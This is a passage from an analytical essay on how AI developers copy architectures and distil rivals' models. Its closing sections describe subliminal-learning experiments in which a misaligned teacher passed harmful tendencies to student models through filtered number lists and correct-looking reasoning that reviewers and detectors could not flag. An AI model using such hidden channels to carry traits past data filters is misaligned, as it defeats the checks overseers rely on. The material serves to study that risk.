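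Liu's reasons partly fit DiMaggio and Powell's theory, since Moonshot copied a proven design to limit its uncertainty. But the company did so only after trying to find a better one. In Haunschild and Miner's terms, that is closer to outcome imitation, which means copying what has worked for others, than to copying what most others do.

### Borrowing and testing at Zhipu

Zhipu found that borrowed techniques don't always work well together. When its researchers combined DeepSeek's latent attention with their own version of the Muon optimizer, the model did worse than with an older kind of attention. It scored 33.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 38.5 for the older kind. Zhipu then changed Muon to treat each attention head separately, which raised the score to 36.7.

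*GLM-5* also adopts DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V3.2 models. A small component called the indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. Zhipu compared this method with several alternatives on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts. At 128,000 tokens, an alternative in which every second layer could see only nearby tokens lost 30 points, the best of the other alternatives lost about 6, and DeepSeek's method lost less than half a point. Zhipu tested DeepSeek's method on a different model from the alternatives, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough that the adoption is hard to attribute to fashion.

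DeepSeek made its method easy to copy accurately. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) links to an open implementation to specify the details unambiguously. A developer can also add the method to a model it has already trained. Zhipu did so with about 20 billion tokens of further training after a short warm-up, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion. The objection that business plans change each time someone copies them hardly applies here.

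By November 2026, Raschka's gallery also showed the method, sometimes modified, in models from Tencent, Mistral, Baidu and Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses it in 24 of its 93 layers. DeepSeek itself had switched to another form of sparse attention in April. MiniMax, Meituan and the Qwen team use sparse attention under names of their own, which do not show how much of it they devised independently.

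Other developers have also adopted Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, a substitute for full attention that needs fewer computing resources. It appears in the gallery in models from Zhipu and the Korean company Upstage. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines it with two DeepSeek designs. A developer that copies from several rivals can therefore end up with a combination that none of them has, rather than a model that resembles one leader's.

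### Other explanations for the similarity

Perhaps the designs are the best available, and any competent laboratory would find them. MiniMax's experience offers some support for this. Its M1 model used a more efficient form of attention, but the company returned to full attention for M2, which Raschka thinks was probably to improve performance. He describes the result as surprisingly similar to Qwen3. Moonshot's failure to beat DeepSeek-V3's architecture is also evidence for this explanation. However, both companies knew the established designs before they ran their experiments. A search that tries small changes to a rival's design may find nothing better and still miss a good design that is very different.

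Common hardware explains some details of model design. Transformers mostly use matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, so designs that rely on other operations start at a disadvantage. According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek chose its number of attention heads to suit NVIDIA's H800 processor, and that number is inappropriate for other hardware. Zhipu, which adapted its model to seven Chinese chip platforms, cut the number of heads by a third. Moonshot also used H800s but halved the number because it cared more about reducing the computation needed for long texts, so even companies with the same processor made different choices. Since NVIDIA made the H800 to comply with US export rules, this is also a small case of the coercive route, in which a government's decision indirectly shaped a model's design.

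Published papers probably explain more of the similarity between models. According to Raschka, many components that recent models share came from research outside the companies that now use them. DeepSeek did not invent the mixture of experts, and its always-active expert goes back to the 2022 DeepSpeed-MoE paper. Two developers that use the same component may have read the same paper without paying attention to each other. Staff who change companies also carry knowledge with them, including unpublished knowledge. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for instance. DiMaggio and Powell would class both published research and staff moves as normative, and both reduce variation as effectively as imitation does.

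### Two laboratories on the same day

The hardest case to classify also involves DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose papers on the reasoning models R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day in January 2025. BestHub's *How DeepSeek and Kimi’s Open‑Source Collaboration Is Redefining China’s AI Landscape* puts the two releases two hours apart, so neither company could have copied the other's finished paper.

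Both companies had trained language models to write out long chains of reasoning, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Neither model relied on tree search, which explores many lines of reasoning as a chess program explores moves, or on a separate model that grades each step. DeepSeek reported trying both methods without success. The two companies used different learning algorithms, which suggests they worked separately.

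But they had a common example to follow. In September 2024, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and had said that its performance improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the method, but other laboratories would have known where to look just from learning that the approach worked. Most plausibly, DeepSeek and Moonshot both imitated OpenAI's direction and then converged on a method, helped by published research available to both.

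BestHub notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot also published papers on sparse attention at the same time, on methods called NSA and MoBA respectively. Both methods divide a text into blocks and select which blocks each token attends to, but they make the selection differently. Later, both companies reworked the residual path, the connection that carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, explains that DeepSeek widened the path, while Moonshot let layers draw on earlier ones with learned weights. If independent work on a shared problem usually leads to similar aims but different mechanisms, then closer agreement than this is a reason to suspect copying.

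### Telling imitation from convergence

Scholars who study manuscripts face a similar problem and look for shared errors. Two scribes can easily write the same correct word independently, but they are unlikely to make the same odd mistake unless one copied the other or both copied a third. Arbitrary details in AI designs can serve the same purpose. Two laboratories could each think of an efficient form of attention, but they are much less likely to each choose exactly 61 layers. Even without Liu's account, that number would have been good evidence that Moonshot started from DeepSeek-V3.

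Useless details are even more informative. Raschka found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models add bias terms (extra learned constants) to their attention layers, which he had not seen since GPT-2 and which researchers commonly regard as redundant. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 has them too. The two developers released their models within about a week of each other, so neither is likely to have copied the feature from the other's release. They more likely inherited it from older designs or code. If so, the bias terms persisted for years without helping any model, because removing them brought little benefit.

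Timing and records of experiments can also help show whether a developer copied a rival. A developer that fixed its design before a rival published cannot have copied the publication, although it may have heard about the work from new employees. If a developer keeps a feature that suits only the rival's hardware, it probably copied without testing. Zhipu was more careful; it noticed that DeepSeek's number of attention heads didn't suit its chips and changed it.

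For the field as a whole, the best evidence would come from repeating Haunschild and Miner's study on AI designs. A researcher would record when each developer adopted each component, how many rivals already used it, how prominent those rivals were and what gains they had reported. If only the reported gains predicted adoption, developers would be learning from results. If prominence still predicted adoption after accounting for those gains, that would indicate mimetic isomorphism. Raschka observes that DeepSeek-V3 gained widespread attention and adoption only after DeepSeek released R1, which had the same architecture and owed its reasoning ability to further training. Prominence may have contributed to that adoption, but R1's fame may just have led more people to read about a design that was already good.

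### Which traits the tests can see

Architecture is the easiest part of a model to compare, but it may have little to do with coherence. Two developers can train the same architecture on different data and get models that behave very differently. Raschka's gallery includes a German-English model that uses the unmodified architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano but has its own training data and recipe. Models that share an architecture can therefore still differ in coherence. Models that share a training recipe may differ less, because training does more than architecture to determine which answers and actions a model prefers.

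In the tests described above, Moonshot and Zhipu chose their designs by prediction error, benchmark scores and running costs, all of which a laboratory can measure clearly before it commits to a large model. Coherence has no such standard measure. The nearest thing in *GLM-5* is a test of "long-term coherence", in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GLM-5 finished with $4,432, the best result among the open models. A rival can see that figure and try to match it, but a model could contradict itself in many ways that never affect the balance. The companies Haunschild and Miner studied learned from outcomes only when those were conspicuous. Their results suggest that, where incoherence doesn't show up in such a score, developers will copy whatever is common or comes from a prominent rival.

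## Whether imitation spreads success or only apparent success

A developer can benefit from copying a design without knowing why it works. AI developers might therefore spread coherence by copying successful competitors, without measuring coherence itself. Imitation would then support the selection argument. Whether this happens depends on how closely visible success is tied to coherence.

### Copying without understanding

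Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximize profits. He argued that uncertainty makes this impossible, because every action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap, but that the market would still produce suitable behaviour. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight.

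Alchian then added imitation. He expected firms to copy whatever the visibly successful ones had in common. Many business conventions, such as a standard markup on costs, may have started this way, and they can work even if firms give bad reasons for following them.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States compete for security, so they copy the military practices of the most capable states. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers and Japan adopted its general staff system. They knew that Prussia had won, but not exactly how much its staff had contributed.

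Even a weak link between success and coherence can make this kind of copying useful. Suppose both are normally distributed among ten AI developers, with a correlation of only 0.3. The most successful of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in success, and therefore about 0.46 standard deviations above the mean in coherence. If the other nine copy its system completely, the field's average coherence will rise by an expected 0.46 standard deviations in a single round. But about three times in ten, the leader will be less coherent than the average developer, and full copying will make the field less coherent. If success and coherence are unrelated, copying the leader is as likely to lower the field's coherence as to raise it.

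At best, copying can bring every system up to the standard of the most coherent one that somebody has built. That standard may be low, because, as Alchian stressed, a firm has to do better only than its actual competitors.

### Failures that nobody sees

A firm looking for practices to copy mostly sees firms that have survived. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the organizational researcher Jerker Denrell showed that this can make risky practices appear to improve performance even if they make no difference on average.

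Suppose 100 firms follow a safe practice and always earn $5 million, while another 100 follow a risky one and earn either $10 million or nothing, with equal probability. Both practices yield $5 million on average. But the firms that earn nothing close down, so an observer finds 100 safe firms earning $5 million and about 50 risky ones earning $10 million. The risky practice seems to double profits, but a firm that adopts it will earn no more on average and has an even chance of closing.

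An article about Denrell's research by Krakovsky (2004) describes a different mistake, which is to credit success to a trait without checking whether people who failed had it too. In Denrell's example, all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks this explains their success, because unsuccessful people do it too. With less familiar traits, people forget to check. At a seminar, Denrell heard that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. He thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities.

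The toothbrushing example is a problem for Alchian's rule of copying what successful firms have in common. If all the leading AI models contradict themselves in the same way, a developer following the rule would keep the contradiction. The developer would have to compare the leaders with a model that lacks the contradiction to discover that it does harm.

Knowing about the bias may not be enough to correct it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) used examples from five very successful companies, including Facebook and Spotify, that each had one founder who graduated from college and another who dropped out. Some participants saw only the graduates, others saw only the dropouts, and a third group saw no examples. All of them then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar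 company, and received a $1 bonus if the person they chose had founded one. The graduate was the choice of 87% of those who had seen graduates, 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. The analysis covered 1,317 people and excluded anyone who had seen examples but couldn't correctly answer questions about how the researchers had chosen them.

The participants were online workers with little other evidence, so engineers who can run experiments should do better. But developers choose which experiments to run partly by reading about rivals' successes, and they have little reason to publish their own failed training runs. One exception is DeepSeek's report that tree search hadn't worked for its reasoning model.

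### Luck at the top

Even with complete records, luck could be mistaken for skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer has a lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A company's long survival is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one also knows how many companies started.

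The leading developer in a competition can be a bad one to imitate, even when skill affects the results. If one training recipe always produces a model that scores 60 on some test, and another produces a 45 or a 65 with equal probability, the second recipe is worse on average, at 55. But if five developers use the second recipe, the chance that at least one scores 65 is 31 in 32, so the top model will nearly always come from the worse recipe. Developers who copy that recipe will score 5 points lower on average than if they had used the first.

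As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be one that took large risks, whatever its average performance. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) credits this general result to the organizational theorist James March. It also describes a case in which the most successful were not the best ones to imitate. Among 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008, those that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. Popular songs become more popular because they are already popular, so early luck can take a mediocre song to the top, and the performer can't repeat the luck.

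Sales of AI products probably involve some of the same feedback, since a product with many users attracts press coverage and investment. Test results are a better guide, because a developer can run a rival's available model on new questions as often as it likes. Repeated testing removes luck from the test results but not from the training, since nobody trains a very large model ten times to find out how often the recipe works.

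In Liu and Tsay's account, copying the most successful remains sensible where they are better on average, even if they were also lucky. It becomes misleading when feedback magnifies small initial differences until rank is only weakly related to quality.

### Fads and their rewards

Imitation can spread worthless practices. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulated firms that respond to perceived failure by copying their most successful peers. Waves of adoption followed even when the innovations had no value.

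Suppose ten firms each use a different practice, none of which has any effect, and chance decides which five have a bad year. Those five switch to the practice of the year's top firm, so that practice now has six users. The next year's top firm therefore has a 60% chance of using it too, and the practice will probably gain more users. But about half its users will also have a bad year, and if the top firm uses something else, they will all switch to that at once. If nobody invents new practices, all ten firms eventually end up using the same useless one.

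The boom-and-bust cycles in Strang and Macy's simulations were most robust when innovations had modest benefits. Perhaps a small benefit helps put some of a practice's users among the top performers but doesn't protect the others from bad years. If coherence gives AI products only a small advantage, methods for improving it could go in and out of fashion in the same way. Fads can arise without dishonest promotion. They still appeared in a later simulation, *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, in which consultants also just copied their highest-performing peers.

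However, a process that produces fads can still do good overall. Strang and Still (2004) found from managers' own accounts that companies pay close attention to prestigious firms as well as high-performing ones. When they changed the simulation so that firms copied an elite whose prestige only partly reflected performance, the firms still benefited collectively. Livan (2019), in *Don't follow the leader*, simulated people trying to climb a ranking and found that copying top performers increased both overall welfare and inequality.

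Firms may also have reasons to follow a fad that does nothing for their performance. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the 1990s, when total quality management, work teams and employee empowerment were popular. They counted press articles linking each company with these techniques. They also identified 36 companies that other researchers, after interviewing managers, had judged to be seriously applying total quality management.

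Those 36 companies did not improve their financial performance significantly more than the others between 1991 and 1995. The estimated effect on a standardized measure of returns was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.18, so the true effect could easily have been zero. But their reputations on *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives and financial analysts rose by 0.35 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, relative to other companies of similar size, performance and earlier reputation. Their chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose more. Press coverage of the techniques improved a company's reputation even after Staw and Epstein allowed for whether it had adopted total quality management.

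This is good evidence for the sociologists' view that organizations can gain legitimacy by imitating others, but weaker evidence that the techniques were useless. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that data on individual factories, or on product defects instead of profits, might have shown benefits. They also note that when most companies have adopted a technique, it can no longer explain much of the difference in their performance. Likewise, if all AI developers copied a method that made their models more coherent, comparing their sales would not show whether the added coherence helped.

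### Designs whose parts depend on one another

Even a practice worth copying can fail if it is copied inaccurately. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), Jan Rivkin modelled a firm's strategy as a set of decisions whose payoffs depend on one another. When the decisions were highly interdependent, small copying errors caused large losses. Rivals that tried to improve their own strategies one step at a time tended to get stuck at combinations that no single change could improve.

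The model in Posen, Yi and Lee (2019), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, makes the cost of errors easy to calculate. A firm makes m decisions, each either right or wrong, and the decisions fall into modules of k. A module contributes to performance only if all k of its decisions are right:

performance = (k/m) × number of modules that are entirely right

Suppose the leader has every decision right and a copier reproduces each one correctly with probability p. The copier's expected performance is then p^k, where k is the number of decisions in each module. If p is 0.9, expected performance is 0.90 when the decisions are independent (k = 1), 0.59 when they come in modules of five, and 0.35 when they come in modules of ten.

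Partial copying has a similar problem. Suppose a copier takes half the leader's decisions and gets half of the rest right by luck. If decisions come in modules of five, and a module works only when all five are right, the copier's expected performance is 0.24 if the copied decisions are scattered at random, but 0.52 if it copies half the modules in full. Zhipu had this kind of trouble when it combined DeepSeek's latent attention with its own version of the Muon optimizer. In *How Much to Copy?* (2010), Csaszar and Siggelkow simulated how broadly a firm should imitate and found that the answer depends on how interdependent the practices are, how similar the firms and their circumstances are, and how long the firm can wait for results.

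Coherence is especially vulnerable to partial copying because it consists in how well a system's choices fit together. Suppose three leading models each have a consistent order of priorities:

| Model | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brevity | Completeness | Caution |
| 2 | Completeness | Caution | Brevity |
| 3 | Caution | Brevity | Completeness |

A fourth developer follows Alchian's rule and, for each pair of priorities, copies what most of the leaders do. Two of the three put brevity before completeness, two put completeness before caution, and two put caution before brevity. The new model therefore has circular preferences, although each of the three models was coherent. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the 18th century. The developer would have avoided it by copying any one of the three models in full.

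When a design's parts depend on one another, developers have a reason to copy all of it, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek-V3's structure. But a complete copy also includes any flaws in the original.

### Carried-along traits

Biologists call this problem genetic hitchhiking. Offspring inherit chromosomes in long stretches, so a gene that helps its carriers spreads together with its neighbours, including useless and slightly harmful ones. The neighbours stop benefiting once crossing over, an exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, separates them from the useful gene. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage needed 768 generations to spread. If crossing over separates that gene from a neighbour about once in 1,000 generations, most copies will still have the original neighbour at the end, but few will if it happens once in 100.

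Culture can spread in the same way. In *Cultural hitchhiking on the wave of advance of beneficial technologies* (2007), Ackland and colleagues modelled the spread of a technology such as farming. Farming can support more people, so farmers expand into new land and take their language and customs with them, even if these have no advantage of their own. In the model, poor land slowed the farmers down, which gave the people already living there time to take up farming without the rest of the culture. Their numbers then grew until they could resist the newcomers, and the language and customs stopped spreading while the technology continued to spread.

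An AI developer that copies one component after testing it resembles the people who took up farming but kept their own language. A developer that can't tell which features made a rival successful has reason to copy them all. The redundant bias terms in gpt-oss and GLM-4.5 may have persisted this way. An inconsistency could too, as long as it does too little harm for anyone to look for it.

Alchian's rule gives some protection against flaws that only a few leaders have. If each leading system independently has a 30% chance of a flaw, a developer that copies one leader has a 30% chance of getting it, while one that follows the rule and copies only what most of five leaders share has a 16% chance. But if each leader has a 70% chance of the flaw, following the rule raises the developer's chance from 70% to 84%.

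The protection from consulting several leaders also depends on their having developed their designs independently. If four of the five copied the fifth, consulting all five is no better than consulting one. In Posen and colleagues' simulations, copying common practices did worse than copying some of the best firm's practices when all firms could observe one another and the same practices suited every firm. Common practices attracted imitators partly because they were common, so bad ones could spread. Copying common practices worked better when different practices suited different groups of firms, because it made firms less likely to adopt a practice that suited only another group.

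Changes of leadership can also help. In simulations from *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021), firms that started out about equally good took turns leading, so their imitators came across a variety of practices. When one firm began well ahead and stayed there, the others mostly copied it. Developers that now combine components from DeepSeek and Moonshot are closer to the first situation, at least in architecture.

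In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated carried-along traits in AI models. Each model has a set of beliefs. A belief can raise or lower the model's test score, and it can be beneficial or harmful in the world. Models with higher scores leave more successors, and in the simplest version each successor copies all of its parent's beliefs.

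When a belief's effect on the score was unrelated to its real value, harmful beliefs that raised the score grew from about 25% of all beliefs to 35%. When the two matched perfectly, none of these harmful beliefs survived. Stronger selection on the score sped up the process but barely changed how many of them remained.

The 35% figure also implies that many beliefs survived despite being bad for the score. If value and score are unrelated, half the score-raising beliefs should be harmful, so about 70% of the surviving beliefs must have been score-raising. The other 30% were the kind that lowers a score. They may have survived because no question tested them, because other beliefs in the same model made up for them, or by chance in a small population.

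### Testing the argument on AI developers

The case that imitation spreads incoherence along with success can be set out as follows:

1. AI developers copy systems that appear successful.
2. A system's apparent success is a poor guide to its coherence.
3. Developers do not separate the features that caused the success from the others.
4. The systems they copy contain inconsistencies, which the copies keep.
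5. Therefore, copying spreads inconsistencies along with whatever made the systems successful.

Premise 1 has good support for the architectures of models with published weights, although Moonshot and Zhipu tested what they copied and didn't rely on a rival's reputation alone. There is less evidence for companies that keep their designs secret.

Premise 2 is plausible but depends on the kind of incoherence. A coding assistant that undoes its own work will fail tasks and score lower. Contradictions between separate conversations may not affect the score at all. Luck and fashion weaken the connection further. But in the example with a correlation of 0.3, apparent success is a fairly poor guide and copying is still useful on average, so the premise must be stronger than the claim that the guide is imperfect. For the kinds of incoherence that affect neither sales nor scores, the correlation could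 be close to zero.

AI developers differ most from Alchian's firms and Waltz's states on premise 3. Prussia's neighbours could not rerun the war of 1870 without Prussia's general staff to see whether it had caused the victory. An AI developer can run a similar test, called an ablation, by training two small models that differ in only one feature and comparing them. If removing the feature makes no difference, it probably did not cause the original model's success. Moonshot tested the number of attention heads in much this way before halving it.

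Alchian doubted that firms could find the best practices by trial and error. The method works only if a firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and never has to get worse before it improves, and these conditions rarely hold. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the pile. He also noted that a changing environment makes results from different times impossible to compare. AI developers can largely avoid this problem by running old and new models on the same test. Ablations, which change one feature at a time, do much to meet Alchian's first condition but not the second, because a developer can reach a design that no single change improves even though a better design exists.

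Imitation generally filters out bad traits well when feedback is frequent, failures are visible and the parts of a design are separable. AI developers get frequent feedback on anything a benchmark measures. They see all of their own failures but see their rivals' only occasionally. Many architectural components can be tested separately, and Zhipu found its problem with Muon in experiments, before it could spoil a finished model. Tests on small models may miss some problems that appear in large ones, but for capability and running costs, developers are much better placed to filter out bad traits than the companies that adopted total quality management were.

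Developers are in a worse position with coherence, because an ablation shows a feature's effect only on what they measure. If a feature lowers prediction error but makes a model's preferences less consistent, an ablation that measures only prediction error will make the feature look beneficial. An inconsistency may also come from thousands of conflicting training examples rather than from any one component, in which case there is no single feature to remove.

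Premise 4 depends on what developers copy. Architecture does little to determine which answers a model will prefer, so a developer that copies only a rival's architecture may avoid most of the rival's inconsistencies, though the developer's own training data will introduce others. A developer that copies a model's outputs or starts from its weights has much less control over what it copies.

The argument is therefore strongest for inconsistencies that no one measures in systems that developers copy whole. It is weakest for those that show up in tests of a single component, and better tests would weaken the argument further. In Eicher's simulations with mutation, harmful beliefs that scored well became significantly less common only when the evaluator got better at recognizing real value and the test kept changing. If developers had a measure of consistency they trusted, they could use it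 to decide what to copy, and imitation would then spread coherence much as it now spreads efficient attention mechanisms.

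## What distillation passes from one model to another

A developer that trains its model on a rival's outputs knows much less about what it has copied than one that borrows a specific component, such as an attention mechanism, because everything about the rival's model helped to shape those outputs. The outputs may pass on skills the developer wants, flaws it would reject, or little more than a writing style.

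### Matching probabilities and training on text

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. Distillation adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities resemble the teacher's.

A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can train on them directly. Write p_T(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and p_S(v) for the student's. A common choice of loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

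loss = Σ p_T(v) · [log p_T(v) − log p_S(v)]

The loss is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.085, and training lowers it by raising the probability the student gives the first token.

The simpler method needs only the teacher's text. The student learns to predict each token y that the teacher wrote, with the loss −log p_S(y). In the example, this loss is 0.69 if the teacher wrote the first token and 1.61 if it wrote the third. Over many samples it averages 0.887, which is the 0.085 from before plus 0.802, a constant that depends only on the teacher. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same probabilities. Training on text usually takes more data, because the text shows which token the teacher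 wrote but not how likely the other tokens were.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a variant called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text itself and is corrected token by token using the teacher's probabilities. Developers increasingly use this method in the later stages of training.

Distillation differs from copying a model's weights, which takes no training and yields an identical model. A distilled student has its own weights and often its own architecture. Distillation also differs from training on AI-written text found on the web. Any model trained on recent web pages learns from some of this text, but nobody chose the teacher, and the pages mix writing by many models and by people.

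Companies can distil their own models by either method, but outsiders usually see only the text those models produce. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) called training on a rival's text "imitation" and kept "distillation" for cases where the developer knows how the teacher works. The politicians and journalists now debating the practice call both "distillation".

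### The dispute over American models

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. According to the Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for an expensive answer and can then train on it repeatedly.

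On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

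American developers had made similar accusations earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges between Claude and three of the companies, according to Just Security. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of.

The American and Chinese governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. The American advisory recognizes it as a useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

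Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them cited a comparison of the same base model trained with and without outputs from American models, which would settle the question.

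If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, so distillation on this scale probably could not have supplied most of a model's general knowledge. But the exchanges far outnumber the thousands of examples in the Shanghai project, and they could have supplied much of the later training that teaches a model how to use that knowledge.

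The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In selection terms, this would reduce variation among AI systems. The size of the reduction depends on what student models inherit from their teachers.

### Style without substance

Gudibande and colleagues ran the best-known early test, when several groups were saying that cheap student models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's.

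Benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT, writing answers of similar length and using lists in the same places. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was wrong throughout.

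Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. If the teacher knows a fact and the student doesn't, training on the teacher's answer may just teach the student to guess confidently, which leads to errors the teacher never made.

Two other results were more favourable to distillation. Students trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test improved markedly. Students also picked up ChatGPT's tendency to refuse offensive requests along with its style, so their writing became less toxic. A developer could get that behaviour without paying anyone to write examples of it.

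### Reasoning, and students that surpass their teachers

Since then, developers have shown that ability can pass as well, at least when the teacher writes out its reasoning and the student starts from a strong base model. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its R1 model. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained this way, solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, while R1 solved 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the model solved 47%.

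This is consistent with the earlier result. A student model can learn from written-out reasoning how to get from a question to an answer, which it can't learn from a bare fact. DeepSeek's students also had far more mathematical knowledge before distillation than the models of 2023. A program can also check the final answers, so DeepSeek could throw out much of R1's faulty reasoning before training any student on it.

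Some students outperform their teachers, which is hard to explain if they inherit their abilities from them. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far above its teacher. GPT-4 inherited this ability mainly from its own base model, which had acquired it in pretraining. The weak teacher's answers mostly indicated which task to do.

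A student can also improve on its teacher by averaging out random mistakes and inconsistencies, but this can make systematic ones worse. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of many different wrong answers. A student that learns these probabilities exactly, and then always gives the most likely answer, will be right every time. But if the teacher gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the same student will always be wrong. Likewise, if the teacher chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, the student's choices will always form that cycle.

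A student trained only on the teacher's best work may also do better than the teacher does on average. This filtering adds a round of selection to the copying, which supports the argument that copying spreads improvements. However, a filter can remove only the flaws it detects.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed how much a filter can miss. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded every response that contained anything other than numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. They also trained a control student on lists from a teacher with no such instruction.

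The researchers repeated this with other animals and with trees. Students named their teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The team read many of the lists and asked language models to look for the trait in them, but neither approach reliably found it.

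More worrying traits passed too. The researchers fine-tuned one teacher on insecure computer code, which made it misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. A student trained on this teacher's lists of numbers, from which the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations such as 666, still became misaligned. The same happened when a student trained on the teacher's mathematical reasoning, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

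The effect depended on the pair of models. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this pattern. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. On a given input, the teacher's output therefore shifts by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With a step size of η, its weights change by s = ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

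d · s = η |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. Whatever the input, the step moves the student in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change makes no difference to the output. The input can be a list of numbers even if d is the change that made the teacher favour owls. If the student starts from other weights, the two outputs no longer differ by Jd, and nothing guarantees that the step helps.

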